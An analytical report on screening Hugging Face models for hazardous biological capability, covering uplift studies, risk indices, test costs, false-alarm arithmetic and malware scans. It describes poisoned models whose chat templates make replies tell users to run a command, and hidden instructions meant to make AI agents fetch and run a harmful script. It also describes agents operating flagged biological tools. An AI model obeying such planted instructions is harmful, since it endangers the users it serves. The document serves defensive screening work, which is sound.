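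Reflection AI ran a small study in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The two models had nearly equal scores on the virology and human pathogen tests, both far above the experts. Yet nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

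The company concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The study only weakly supports this, because it had no group working without a model and the result for Kimi K3 depends mostly on one person. It shows that a model can beat experts on a test without making most beginners competent. It provides no evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist, who could ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

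### Using low scores to discard models

Developers use these tests mainly to argue that a release adds little risk. Meta reported that the Code World Model generally performed no better than comparable open models, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase risk. Reflection AI made a similar case for Beam, arguing that other open models could already do about as much in dangerous biology, but it did not claim that Beam knew little about the subject.

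The argument is reasonable, since an attacker gains little from a second model with the same abilities, but the standard becomes looser with every strong release. The best score on text-only VCT was 40.7% in Meta's comparison and 56.4% in Reflection AI's later one, so a model could stand out in the first but not in the second. Meta also didn't test what its model could do after harmful fine-tuning, which is the main concern on a hub full of derivatives.

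A screener could apply the same reasoning to derivatives and keep only those that beat the best well-known model in some hazardous subject. This would greatly shorten the list, but it would work only if specialists had already examined the well-known models, because if one of those is hazardous, so are many derivatives that match it. It would also discard a small fine-tune that is nearly as good as Beam but runs on a laptop, even though few people own a computer that can run Beam's 501 billion parameters.

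When the aim is to discard models safely, the most important errors are those that make a capable model look weak. Lowering the cut-off or adding questions helps with random error, but neither helps if a formatting fault or a refusal has reduced a score to zero. If this happens to 5% of hazardous models, the test will miss them however many questions it has.

A screener can catch many of these faults by adding some easy, harmless questions in the same format. Meta similarly ran common tests of general ability on the three comparison models to check that its setup had not weakened them. If a model can't answer easy questions about cell biology, it may be too weak to be dangerous, or the test program may be running it incorrectly. The screener should try the parent model's settings before discarding it. If a model answers the easy questions but refuses the virology ones, it needs a different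 test, such as scoring by answer probabilities or testing an uncensored relative. The test shows that a model lacks the virology knowledge only if the model answers in the right format, does not refuse and still gets the virology questions wrong. That model would still need a separate test for chemistry or computer security.

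## What screens of biological AI tools have shown

Researchers have cut long lists of biological AI tools down to short ones at least twice. The research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. Epoch AI released a database of AI models in biology in 2026. Both teams started from scientific papers instead of a hub and judged the tools from written descriptions without running them. The two projects are still the closest precedents for screening a hub, and they cover the specialised models that a screen designed for chatbots would miss.

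### How the Global Risk Index reached 57 tools

The Index covers AI tools that predict or design biological material such as proteins, genomes and small molecules. Its developers defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and searched for tools in each. Zakaria (2026) gives the numbers at each stage in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe.

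| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Found by a literature search | 890 |
| Added by experts | 196 |
| Added by a targeted search | 45 |
| Long list | 1,131 |
| Shortlist with potential frontier capabilities | 367 |
| Assessed in detail | 57 |

Chan and colleagues seem to cite the same analysis but give a total of 1,107 tools. In both versions, the tools are spread across 76 countries.

The three searches found 1,131 different tools in total. A screener who used only the literature search would have missed 241 of them, or 21%. Some of the 241 probably had papers that didn't match the search terms.

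The first cut kept tools that might be among the most capable of their kind. The second cut left 57 finalists, which Zakaria describes as a "minimal set" chosen to balance the tasks within each category, the types of tool and the capabilities that someone could misuse. This is a sensible way to describe a field, but it doesn't find every dangerous tool, because there was little reason to assess two shortlisted tools that did the same worrying thing in the same way.

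The developers gave 13 of the 57 finalists the highest risk rating. If the other 310 shortlisted tools deserved that rating equally often, there would be about 71 more. The real number could be much lower, because the developers may have picked the most worrying tools first. The base rate for the long list is therefore between about 1% and 7%, assuming that the first cut removed no high-risk tools. The rate for a whole hub would be far lower, since most of its models have nothing to do with biology.

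### What the ratings measure

The developers rated each finalist on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined these into one rating. They rated 13 tools "Red", 15 "Amber" and the other 29 as needing no immediate action. Red indicates high concern and Amber calls for case-by-case follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a description of the successor project. Several Red tools perform functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

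A Red rating therefore differs from a finding of hazardous capability. An unreleased tool would presumably score lower than an equally capable one that anyone can download. Counting availability makes sense for a government deciding where to act first, but every public model on a hub is available. A screener who copied the Index's method would have to rate capability separately and revise a restricted tool's rating if somebody uploaded its weights.

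The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study, whose figures match the Index, in which 61.5% of the high-risk tools (8 of 13) were fully open source. This is one of the best-known results, but it doesn't show that dangerous tools are unusually open, because the ratings counted availability and so open tools were more likely to be rated Red. The analysis that Chan and colleagues cite is more informative because it compared capability with accessibility directly, and it found no correlation. Developers are apparently no more likely to keep their more dangerous tools off public sites than their other tools.

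Zakaria also presents the Index as a first stage, used to choose tools for deeper assessment, and recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming (tests in which experts try to misuse a tool) for the priority ones. Until someone publishes results from such tests, there is no way to know how many of the 13 are less capable than their papers suggest, or how many of the 29 are more capable.

Outsiders can't easily check the ratings either. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a weekend hackathon, reports that the public version doesn't name the 57 finalists. Manlangit and colleagues took the omission to be a deliberate precaution and assembled a substitute list of protein-engineering models from Epoch AI's data. Other RAND researchers have used a private version that includes the names. A hub would need that version, or a similar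 list of its own, to match the ratings to repositories.

### How Epoch AI filtered 34,000 papers

Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers for biology models released since September 2024 and found about 34,000 candidates. It used language models for most of the reading.

GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then processed each title and abstract and marked the paper's relevance as "yes", "no" or "maybe". The researchers kept the "maybe" papers because they considered missing a relevant paper worse than reading an irrelevant one. In the second round, a language model applied a similar test to the full text of the remaining papers. The researchers manually downloaded 478 papers that their program couldn't fetch, and left out another 165 that they would have had to buy individually.

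Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, extracted information from the papers that passed both rounds, including details of each biological AI model's training data, accessibility and safeguards. The researchers told it to support each entry with a short quotation from the paper and to leave a field blank if it found none. The quotations would let a reviewer check an entry in seconds. By contrast, nobody checked the labels from 10a Labs' search for uncensored models.

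The final database contains 1,196 models. The researchers reviewed 72 "notable" ones by hand. For the other 1,124, they relied on the language models but checked every entry that recorded a safeguard. A model counted as notable if, for example, it came from a prominent group, appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, had a paper with more than 100 citations, or had a code repository with more than 1,000 stars from users.

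These criteria measure prominence, so they have the same weakness as download counts. A little-known model that predicts how a virus will behave would get no manual review unless the researchers picked it for another reason. This isn't a flaw in Epoch AI's work, because it was building a database, not ranking hazards. But a screener using the same method would need a different rule for choosing which models experts review, such as including every model in the categories closest to pathogens.

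Epoch AI does not estimate how many relevant papers it discarded in its two rounds. The Index doesn't provide an independent check, because Epoch AI adapted the Index's categories and started from search terms that the Index's developers supplied. If those terms don't cover a type of tool, both lists could be missing it.

### Safeguards, access and family trees

Very few of the papers address misuse. Only 2.3% of the models have a documented risk-related evaluation, meaning a test of whether the model can do something dangerous. Formal risk assessments, such as consulting biosecurity experts before release, are documented for 2.5% of the models, and safeguards for 3.2%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier survey of 375 biological tools that found almost the same share with any safeguards, 3%.

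Even these low figures come mostly from large general-purpose language models, which Epoch AI included with the specialised ones. Its percentages imply roughly the following numbers of models.

| Documented in the paper | Large language models | All other models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 18 | 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation | 19 | 9 |
| Safeguards | 21 | 17 |

About nine of the nearly 1,200 other models, or fewer than 1%, therefore have a reported test of dangerous capability. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them. The safeguard figure could also be slightly low, because Epoch AI checked the safeguards its language model found but did not check the papers where it found none. Even so, a screener would probably find almost no existing test results to reuse.

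Epoch AI recorded open weights for 23% of the models, or about 275, and these are the ones a hub could host. The true share is probably higher, because Epoch AI counted a model as open only if its paper explicitly mentioned the release, and some groups upload their weights after publication. Other groups publish what is needed to rebuild a model: about 46% of the models have open training data and 28% have open training code. Most of the models are also small compared with language models, so someone who had no part in the original work could rebuild one that is missing from a hub and upload it.

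Testing models by lineage would save less work here than it does for chat models. Of the 1,196 models, 253 are fine-tunes. The most common base is ESM-2, a family of models trained on millions of protein sequences, with 58 fine-tunes. The next three bases have 29 between them. The remaining 166 fine-tunes are spread over other bases, and more than 900 models are not recorded as fine-tunes. Even if one worst-case test could cover everything built on ESM-2, that would be only about 5% of the database.

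### The planned Risk Index Observatory

A list of biological tools soon goes out of date. Zakaria reports that most of the Index's 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and Epoch AI's total suggests about 70 new models a month. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is developing the Risk Index Observatory, a continuously updated platform, to replace them.

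RAND wants to eventually use automated web searches to detect new tools almost as soon as they appear. A language model specialised in the field would do a preliminary risk screening based on the tools' technical descriptions. Experts would then assess the capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse of the tools it prioritised. The public would see summaries on a website, while trusted government users would get the detailed assessments.

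RAND also plans a calculator for developers. Before releasing a tool, a developer would enter its characteristics and how they intend to release it, and the calculator would estimate its risk and suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. A hub could offer a similar form at upload, though it would depend on honest answers.

The Observatory does not seem to be running yet. RAND's project description still listed it as under development in late August 2026. An entry dated 1 June 2026 on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* topic page describes the platform in the present tense, but RAND doesn't appear to have announced a launch. There is therefore no evidence yet on how well the automated triage agrees with the experts. The 57 existing ratings would be a natural first test, although 13 Red tools are too few to estimate recall precisely. If the triage flagged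 12 of the 13, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

### From papers to repositories

The most useful lesson for a hub is that papers contain much of the information that model cards lack, because scientists usually have to describe their data to get published. Epoch AI found named training datasets for 1,009 (84%) of the 1,196 models it surveyed. The figure in Longpre and colleagues' Hugging Face sample was 39%, though that is a share of downloads rather than of models.

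This makes simple filters more practical. For example, 38 of the models in Epoch AI's database used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences that developers mainly use for models of pathogens. An expert could read 38 papers in a few weeks. Many of the models would be harmless tools for vaccine research or outbreak tracking, but the list would be short and relevant.

Papers also make it easier to judge what a tool is for. Several groups separate tools that design or predict from tools that only analyse existing material. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by large AI companies, concentrates on tools for design, engineering, optimisation and planning experiments, and gives less attention to tools for classification or quality control. Epoch AI similarly excluded models that only interpret protein measurements.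 On a hub, a language model could apply this rule to the linked paper where there is one, but a two-sentence model card often wouldn't contain enough information.

These screens miss models that have no paper. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a protein model will probably upload it without writing one, and someone who wants to avoid attention certainly will. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it knows little about models that drug and biotechnology companies develop in-house. General databases can omit even published tools. Manlangit and colleagues found that Epoch AI's general database of AI models had only the original member of one protein-design family, while its specialised data had three newer members.

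The gap matters less for specialised biological models, whose developers mostly publish, than for chat models. Few people who fine-tune a chat model on virology write a paper about it, so a screener would still need to search the hub itself for derivatives of language models.

Doing both would also help to estimate how many models each search had missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by catching and marking some and then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch:

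estimated total ≈ (found by search 1 × found by search 2) ÷ found by both

Suppose a search of papers finds 275 biological models with open weights, a search of the hub finds 200, and 110 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 275 × 200 ÷ 110, or 500. Together, the searches found 365 different models, so they missed about 135. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a model more likely to be on the other. But a well-documented model is easier to find both ways, so the estimate will tend to be too low. It is still better than no estimate, and it requires no testing.

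Matching papers to repositories takes further work. A paper may describe one model that exists on the hub in three sizes and a dozen copies, or the weights may be only on a university's website. Once a screener has found the right files, somebody still has to test the model, for example with BioRiskEval. A paper reports results obtained with its authors' own settings and data, so the uploaded version may perform better or worse.

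### Agents that operate biological tools

Running a biological tool often takes more skill than using a chatbot. Many of these tools have no simple interface, so users have to prepare data in the right format, choose settings and fix errors in the code. This has probably stopped some people who might misuse the tools from using them. But a language-model agent, which can browse the web and run programs by itself, might do these steps for the user.

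Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested this for RAND with seven leading language models, some of them open-weight. They first asked the models 61 questions about which tool suits a given purpose. Of these, 32 described only a function, such as designing a protein, and 29 described a biological goal that carried some risk. They asked each question twice, once with 53 tools to choose from, drawn from the private version of the Index, and once with no options. The models could search the web.

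Many of the seven models scored around 80% on the simple questions, with or without the list of options. A random choice from the 53 tools would rarely be right. All seven did worse on the questions with a risky goal, partly because closed models often refused or a filter blocked their answers. But models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The results on the simple questions alone suggest that leaving tool names out of a public report gives limited protection, because an agent can often suggest a suitable tool when given only the function.

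In the second part, Lee and colleagues asked the agents to operate two tools the Index had flagged as high priority. The agents had to navigate each tool's code, locate the right data and run the program for two different proteins. They often succeeded, but most were not fully reliable, and results varied with the protein. Many failures came from mishandled data and from mistakes in working without supervision. Adding more biological detail to the instructions didn't consistently help, so even an expert might find it hard to predict what an agent needs to be told.

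The tasks were deliberately basic. Lee and colleagues graded whether the agents followed a sensible procedure. They did no laboratory work and did not check whether any protein design would function. They also had no group of people attempting the tasks unaided, so the study can't show how much an agent adds. Still, the results look like a clear advance on earlier ones. Lee and colleagues note that when OpenAI tested several models on a task with AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, the best succeeded 10% of the time and the others never did. OpenAI's task was different from theirs, so the improvement is hard to measure precisely.

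If agents become able to run these tools reliably, a tool's hazard will depend partly on which agents are available. A rating that treats a tool as safe because few people can use it could become wrong when a better agent appears, even though the tool's weights haven't changed. Zakaria similarly warns that technical complexity is not the same as safety and that connecting these tools to general-purpose AI could make them easier to misuse. Refusals by closed models offer some protection for now, but not against someone who pairs a downloaded tool with an uncensored open-weight agent, and both may be on the same hub.

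A screener can't test every tool with every agent. 57 tools and 20 agents would make 1,140 pairs, before counting projects that use several tools together. It would be more practical to test each high-priority tool with the strongest open-weight agent available, and repeat the test when a clearly better agent is released. It would also help to record which agents use which tools. Epoch AI's database has a field for this, but Hugging Face's lineage tags don't cover it, so an agent that calls a protein model without changing it would not appear in that model's family tree.

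## The arithmetic of cost and false alarms

Even one test per model adds up on a hub with more than three million repositories. The cost of a screen with several stages is

total cost = sum over stages of (models entering the stage × cost per model)

The early stages process millions of models for a fraction of a cent each. Far fewer reach the last stage, which costs thousands of dollars per model. Their number depends mostly on how many harmless models the automated tests flag by mistake.

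### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face has already put thousands of the hub's models through a common set of automated tests for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page gives a total of more than 11,000 models since 2023. From June 2024 the leaderboard used six tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions.

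Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) reports that the company tested more than 3,000 models in the first seven months of that version, or about 14 a day. The hub now gains about 2,500 repositories a day. The company ran the tests on GPUs (the processors that do most of the computing for AI) that were idle between other jobs.

The leaderboard's result files record how long each run took, and Hugging Face used that time to calculate the run's carbon emissions. Hugging Face's *C02 calculation* page lists the constants: eight GPUs drawing 5.6 kilowatts together, and 0.2698 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour. A reader who has only the emissions figure can work backwards to the computing time:

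GPU-hours = 8 × kg of CO₂ ÷ (5.6 × 0.2698) ≈ 5.3 × kg of CO₂

*Proposal for new column*, a request by Yuma42 on the leaderboard's discussion page, lists the 20 entries with the highest scores per kilogram of CO₂ and the 20 with the lowest. Their CO₂ figures, converted to GPU-hours, cover a wide range.

| Model size | Shortest run listed | Longest run listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | 0.2 GPU-hours | 0.6 GPU-hours |
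| 7 to 8 billion parameters | about 3 GPU-hours | 253 GPU-hours |
| 32 billion parameters or more | 46 GPU-hours | 567 GPU-hours |

These are extremes, so they do not give a typical figure. Hugging Face reports that the better community models with fewer than 10 billion parameters needed less than 5 kilograms, or about 26 GPU-hours. Size explains only part of the variation. Some base models kept writing until they reached the length limit, because the instruction-following test gave them no signal to stop. A screener who scores answer probabilities, without having the model write anything, would avoid that extra computation.

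If the 3,000 models averaged 5 kilograms each, they used about 79,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, that would cost between $160,000 and $320,000.

The leaderboard closed in March 2025. Announcing the closure in a post on the hub, burtenshaw argued that sharing the load among many community leaderboards was more sustainable than having one company evaluate every model. The post gives no costs, so it is hard to tell how much the computing bill mattered. Keeping the tests useful was also a burden. Hugging Face had replaced the original tests in 2024 after scores levelled off, and *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article about that change, describes test questions leaking into training data as a growing problem. One developer who objected to the closure suggested changing the tests every few months and moving large models to a paid leaderboard.

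A screener would have a harder job than the leaderboard's staff did. Developers who submitted models to the leaderboard wanted good scores, so they had a reason to make sure the models ran. Even so, some fine-tunes scored far below expectations because their training had tied them to a different prompt format.

### Running every model

Lin and colleagues considered it infeasible to find uncensored models by testing each one. They counted 700,000 language models on Hugging Face in June 2024 and at least ten minutes to install each:

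700,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 117,000 machine-hours

One machine would need about 13 years. But the models can be installed in parallel, so 1,000 machines could finish in five days. With one GPU per machine, the installation would cost between $230,000 and $470,000 at the prices assumed above. Few university groups could spend that on one step of a study, but "infeasible" is too strong a word for a large company or a government institute.

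Transferring the weights takes time too. If 850,000 models average 14 gigabytes each, or about seven billion parameters, they total about 12 million gigabytes. Downloading them all would take 110 days over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or 11 days over ten such connections. The screener can delete each model after testing it, so it doesn't need to store the whole collection.

The ten minutes also covers only installing a model. The test itself could take from a few minutes to several days of GPU time, depending on the model's size and how much text it has to generate. A screener could therefore run every model, but only with a short test.

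### Nine hits and 8,500 false alarms

Suppose a screener starts with 850,000 models, about the number with at least 200 downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data, and 10 of them are hazardous. An automated test with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9 of the hazardous models and about 8,500 of the 849,990 harmless ones, so only about one in 945 flagged models would be hazardous.

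A 1% false-positive rate sounds low, but there are 85,000 times as many harmless models as hazardous ones. The precision of the test, the share of flagged models that are hazardous, is

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Raising recall from 90% to 100% would find only one more hazardous model and would not reduce the number of false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 7,650 false alarms.

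The screener could instead give the flagged models another test. If the tests have the same error rates and make their errors independently, the list shrinks quickly.

| Independent tests a model must fail | Hazardous models kept, out of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.0 | 8,500 | 0.1% |
| Two | 8.1 | 85 | 9% |
| Three | 7.3 | about 1 | 90% |

If the screener keeps only models that fail all three tests, the list has very few false alarms but misses more than a quarter of the hazardous models. If the screener instead keeps every model that fails either of two tests, recall rises to 99%, but there are about 17,000 false alarms, twice as many as with one test.

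All of this depends on the invented figure of 10 hazardous models. If there were 1,000, the first test would correctly flag 900 of them and raise about 8,500 false alarms, so nearly one flagged model in ten would be hazardous. Experts would then find hazardous models regularly and might not need another test. The design of a screen therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody has measured.

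### A worked estimate

The estimate below uses the same 850,000 candidates and two independent tests, a short one for every candidate and a longer one for those it flags. Few of the prices come from published figures, so the table labels each assumption.

| Item | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a repository's card | $0.0006 | $0.006 | Average card length measured in 2025; price of a language model assumed |
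| Storing a model's weights | $0 | $0.28 | Low: delete after testing. High: 14 gigabytes for a month at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte |
| GPU time, short test | 0.25 hours | 26.5 hours | Low: ten minutes to install, five assumed for the test. High: 5 kg of CO₂ on the leaderboard |
| GPU price per hour | $2 | $4 | Assumed |
| Models that need manual repair | 5% | 20% | Assumed |
| Cost of one repair | $6.25 | $50 | Low: 15 minutes at $25 an hour. High: 30 minutes at $100. Times and higher wage assumed |
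| GPU time, longer test | 26.5 hours | 300 hours | Low: as above. High: a slow run of a large model on the leaderboard |
| Expert assessment | $8,000 | $24,000 | Assumed: one week for two people at $100 an hour, or three at $200 |

The $25 hourly wage comes from Longpre and colleagues, who paid annotators that much to fill in missing model information. Someone who can repair a failed test run would probably cost more, so the high case uses $100.

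| Stage | Models entering | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cards and metadata | 3.27 million | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Storing weights | 850,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Short test | 850,000 | $425,000 | $90 million |
| Manual repairs | 42,500 (low) or 170,000 (high) | $270,000 | $8.5 million |
| Longer test | 8,509 | $450,000 | $10 million |
| Expert assessment | 93 | $740,000 | $2.2 million |
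| **Total** | | **$1.9 million** | **$111 million** |

The cases differ mostly in the length of the short test. The high case gives every model a run as long as one of the longer ones on the leaderboard, which would be a poor design for an early stage. A competent screener should get much closer to the low case, though a few large models could still raise the total computing time. If 2% of the candidates needed 300 GPU-hours each and the rest needed about 3, the large ones would take two-thirds of the total. It would make sense to give them a shorter test or send them straight to experts.

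Skipping the longer test would save $450,000, but experts would then have to assess 8,509 models instead of 93. In the low case, that would cost $68 million and take one team 164 years, and computing would be about 1% of the total cost. Even in the high case, expert assessment would cost $204 million, more than twice as much as running the short test on every candidate.

Adding a third test would save less than adding the second did. With the same error rates, it would spare the experts about 85 assessments, saving $680,000 in the low case, but would miss another 0.8 hazardous models on average. Leaving it out therefore costs about $840,000 for each additional hazardous model found. That seems reasonable if a hazardous model could contribute to an attack that kills thousands of people.

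The estimate leaves out the cost of writing the tests, running the organisation and securing the results. It also does not cover hazardous models that the download cut-off removed before testing began.

### Why real tests share their errors

False alarms fall from 8,500 to 85 only if the longer test flags just 1% of the harmless models that the short test flagged. This is optimistic, because two tests often flag the same harmless model for the same reason. A model built for vaccine research may have a card that mentions viruses, a virology dataset tag and a high score on a virology test. All three signals are accurate, and two virology tests would probably both flag the model.

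If the longer test flagged 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,550 would reach the experts. Assessing them would cost about $20 million in the low case and take one team 49 years.

Shared errors do have the advantage of raising combined recall. If both tests tend to miss the same hazardous models, the longer test is more likely to catch the ones that the short test flags. Combined recall would then be between 81%, the figure for independent tests, and 90%.

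Malware scanning shows how different scanners can share false alarms. Some models are stored as pickle files, which can run code when opened, so scanners search them for suspicious functions. JFrog (2025) analysed all the Hugging Face models that scanners had marked unsafe for this reason and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. Many contained a function that malware sometimes uses but ordinary machine-learning software also needs. The relevant scanners on the site even flagged a harmless test file that was named to indicate that any detection would be a false positive. Another scanner that searches for the same function would not have helped.

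JFrog's scanner extracts the code from a flagged file and analyses what it does. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page gives the same reason for this step, which is that code inside a model's weights is not always malicious. In a press release, JFrog (2025) says its scanner found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had identified. JFrog sells the product, so it has an interest in making other scanners look bad. But the principle of checking flagged files with a different kind of evidence is sound, and it also applies to capability. After a multiple-choice virology test, a practical task or a private set of questions would probably remove more false alarms than another public multiple-choice test.

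JFrog also reports that scanners had marked more than 28,000 models on the hub as suspicious, including legitimate ones with millions of downloads, and argues that so many alarms lead users to ignore the label. Experts who have examined 900 harmless models in a row might become less careful too.

### The malware scan of November 2026

Düzgün's scan covered 3,273,389 repositories and found five malicious ones, or one in about 655,000. This is rarer than the 10 in 850,000 assumed above. A rule with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 33,000 false alarms, so a scan for something this rare needs a much lower false-positive rate.

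The malicious files could be identified because the attackers had left traces in known places. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes two campaigns. In the one Düzgün studied most closely, attackers had added a Windows program to the end of a model file, after the weights, in a part that software running the model does not read. They had also changed the chat template, the text that controls how a conversation is formatted for the model, so that its replies began with a command for the user to run. In the other campaign, which involved three repositories, attackers hid instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a harmful script.

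A program can check for both without running the model. *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃, 2026) reports that the free tool released after the scan examines the beginning and end of a file remotely, so the user does not need to download the whole model.

An earlier project for the software company Splunk gives a better idea of how long this takes. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined the chat templates of GGUF models, of which Hugging Face listed 156,838 in January 2026. Hodgkinson's first program needed up to two minutes per repository. A rewritten version read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file and took about ten seconds. At that speed, checking the whole collection one repository at a time would take about 18 days, although Hugging Face's limits on requests slowed the program down.

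The human part was even smaller because many models had identical templates. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 distinct records, and further comparison left about 50 templates for a person to read. Hodgkinson found nothing malicious in them. In a similar audit of 185,000 GGUF models, *Canary*, a small developer's site, reports 24 dangerous templates and claims no false positives, although it also describes its findings as prompts for review, not verdicts. The two audits covered different numbers of models and used different rules, which may explain the gap. Still, they searched much the same files and found 0 and 24 dangerous templates, so even a file scan needs someone to check what it misses.

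A broad rule produces far more work. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports issues in 51,700 models, from a scan of 4.47 million model versions across 1.41 million repositories. The company's scanner treats any ability to run code as a risk, whatever the code is for. This is a sensible warning for users, who can choose another model, but most of the 51,700 would be false alarms for someone looking for deliberate attacks.

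Hazardous capability is harder to find than malware. A file scanner can check a known location against an exact rule, such as "no executable program after the weights", but a model's virology knowledge is spread across its weights, and there is no exact rule for how much is too much. The scanner can read 20 megabytes, while a capability test has to load and run 14 gigabytes. An analyst can read a suspicious template in minutes, while an expert may need a week to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Hodgkinson could reduce 156,838 models to 50 templates because the text was often identical, but fine-tunes rarely have identical weights, so a screener can group them only approximately.

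The malware scans show that an outsider can repeatedly visit every repository on the hub. That is enough to collect metadata and compare files, but it does not make the later tests any easier.

### Testing a random sample

A screener with little money could test a random sample of models instead of all 850,000. Suppose experts assess 3,000 and find none hazardous. The true base rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the hazardous models. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the base rate *p* at which a sample this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

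(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

A base rate of 0.1% would mean about 850 hazardous models among the 850,000. After 3,000 weeks of work, costing $24 million in the low case, the experts still could not rule out several hundred dangerous models. If their assessments caught only 90% of hazardous models, the limit would rise from about 850 to about 940.

Random sampling is poorly suited to finding rare things. If there are 10 hazardous models, a sample of 3,000 has about a 3.5% chance of including even one. Raising that chance to 95% would require testing about 220,000 models, a quarter of the total. A sample of 3,000 would have had less than a 0.5% chance of including any of the five malicious repositories that Düzgün found among 3.27 million.

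A sample is much more useful for measuring how often a screen raises false alarms. If the screener runs the short test on 3,000 random models and the test flags 30, experts can check those 30 in 30 weeks. If all of them are harmless, the false-positive rate is about 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The screener would then know roughly how many false alarms to expect from the full hub before paying to test it. The sample would not measure recall, because it would probably contain no hazardous models. To measure recall, the screener needs models that experts already know are hazardous, perhaps ones they have trained for the purpose on a secure computer.

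Sampling also works better within a small group. Suppose the cards, linked papers and lineage records point to 10,000 specialist models in biology, and experts assess a random 3,000 and find none hazardous. If the group contained nine hazardous models, the chance of missing them all would be about 4%, so the experts could be 95% confident that there were no more than eight. The same amount of work gives a limit of eight instead of 850, although this limit doesn't cover models outside the group.

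### Keeping up with new uploads

A complete screen starts to go out of date on the day it ends. At a net gain of 2,500 repositories a day, about 650 new candidates would arrive daily, or 237,000 a year, if the same share qualify for testing as in the first screen (26%). Screening them would cost about 28% of the original bill every year, or $530,000 in the low case and $31 million in the high case.

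A 1% false-positive rate produces six or seven false alarms a day. If an independent longer test filtered these first, about 24 a year would reach the experts, and one team could handle them in half a year. Without the longer test, 46 teams would have to work all year to keep up.

With a download cut-off, new models are tested only after many people have downloaded them. Testing every new upload immediately would avoid that delay but roughly quadruple the yearly cost.

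A model can also change after it passes a screen. According to 黃, the attackers in the November campaign first offered models that worked normally, then altered the chat templates on 26 November, after people had begun downloading the models. By the time Hugging Face removed all five repositories on 29 November, users had downloaded them 2,807 times. An uploader could replace a model's weights in the same way after it had passed. Comparing checksums would reveal the change with almost no computation, and the screener could then retest only that model.

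Each time the screener replaces the short test with a better one, it has to retest every model already on the hub, not only screen new uploads. The leaderboard's history suggests that the test may need replacing once a year. In the low case, that would add about $425,000 a year in computing time, plus the cost of repairing failed runs.

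## Who could pay for screening and why no one has

In the low case, a first screen of Hugging Face would cost about $1.9 million, which many companies, governments and foundations could afford. No organisation has publicly said it has paid for one. A search of news coverage up to the end of November 2026 found no hub, institute or government that had announced a programme to test a hub's models for hazardous capability. The search did not cover the websites of the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the EU AI Office or SecureBio, so one of them could have a small programme that the press missed. A government could also be screening in secret to keep a list of hazardous models from attackers.

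Anyone can download public weights, so the candidates differ mainly in what else they have.

| Candidate | Download logs | Computing power | Restricted questions and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Enough for a short test; far more if Nvidia buys it | Would probably need a partner |
| Developers of base models | Only if Hugging Face shares them | Very large at the leading companies | Yes, at the leading companies |
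| Government institutes | Only if Hugging Face shares them | Moderate | Yes |
| Non-profits | Only if Hugging Face shares them | Small | Yes, at SecureBio and RAND |

### Hugging Face and Nvidia

Hugging Face is in the best position to do the screening. It already stores every public model, so it would not have to download them, and it has internal download logs and experience running its leaderboard. But it would probably need outside help with biology and chemistry, because few software companies employ virologists and the most useful test questions are restricted.

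The company does act on some dangerous models. Its content policy bans models designed for cyberattacks, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October the company removed one that its uploader had marketed for that purpose. Staff can enforce such a rule by reading a model's description, without testing what the model can do.

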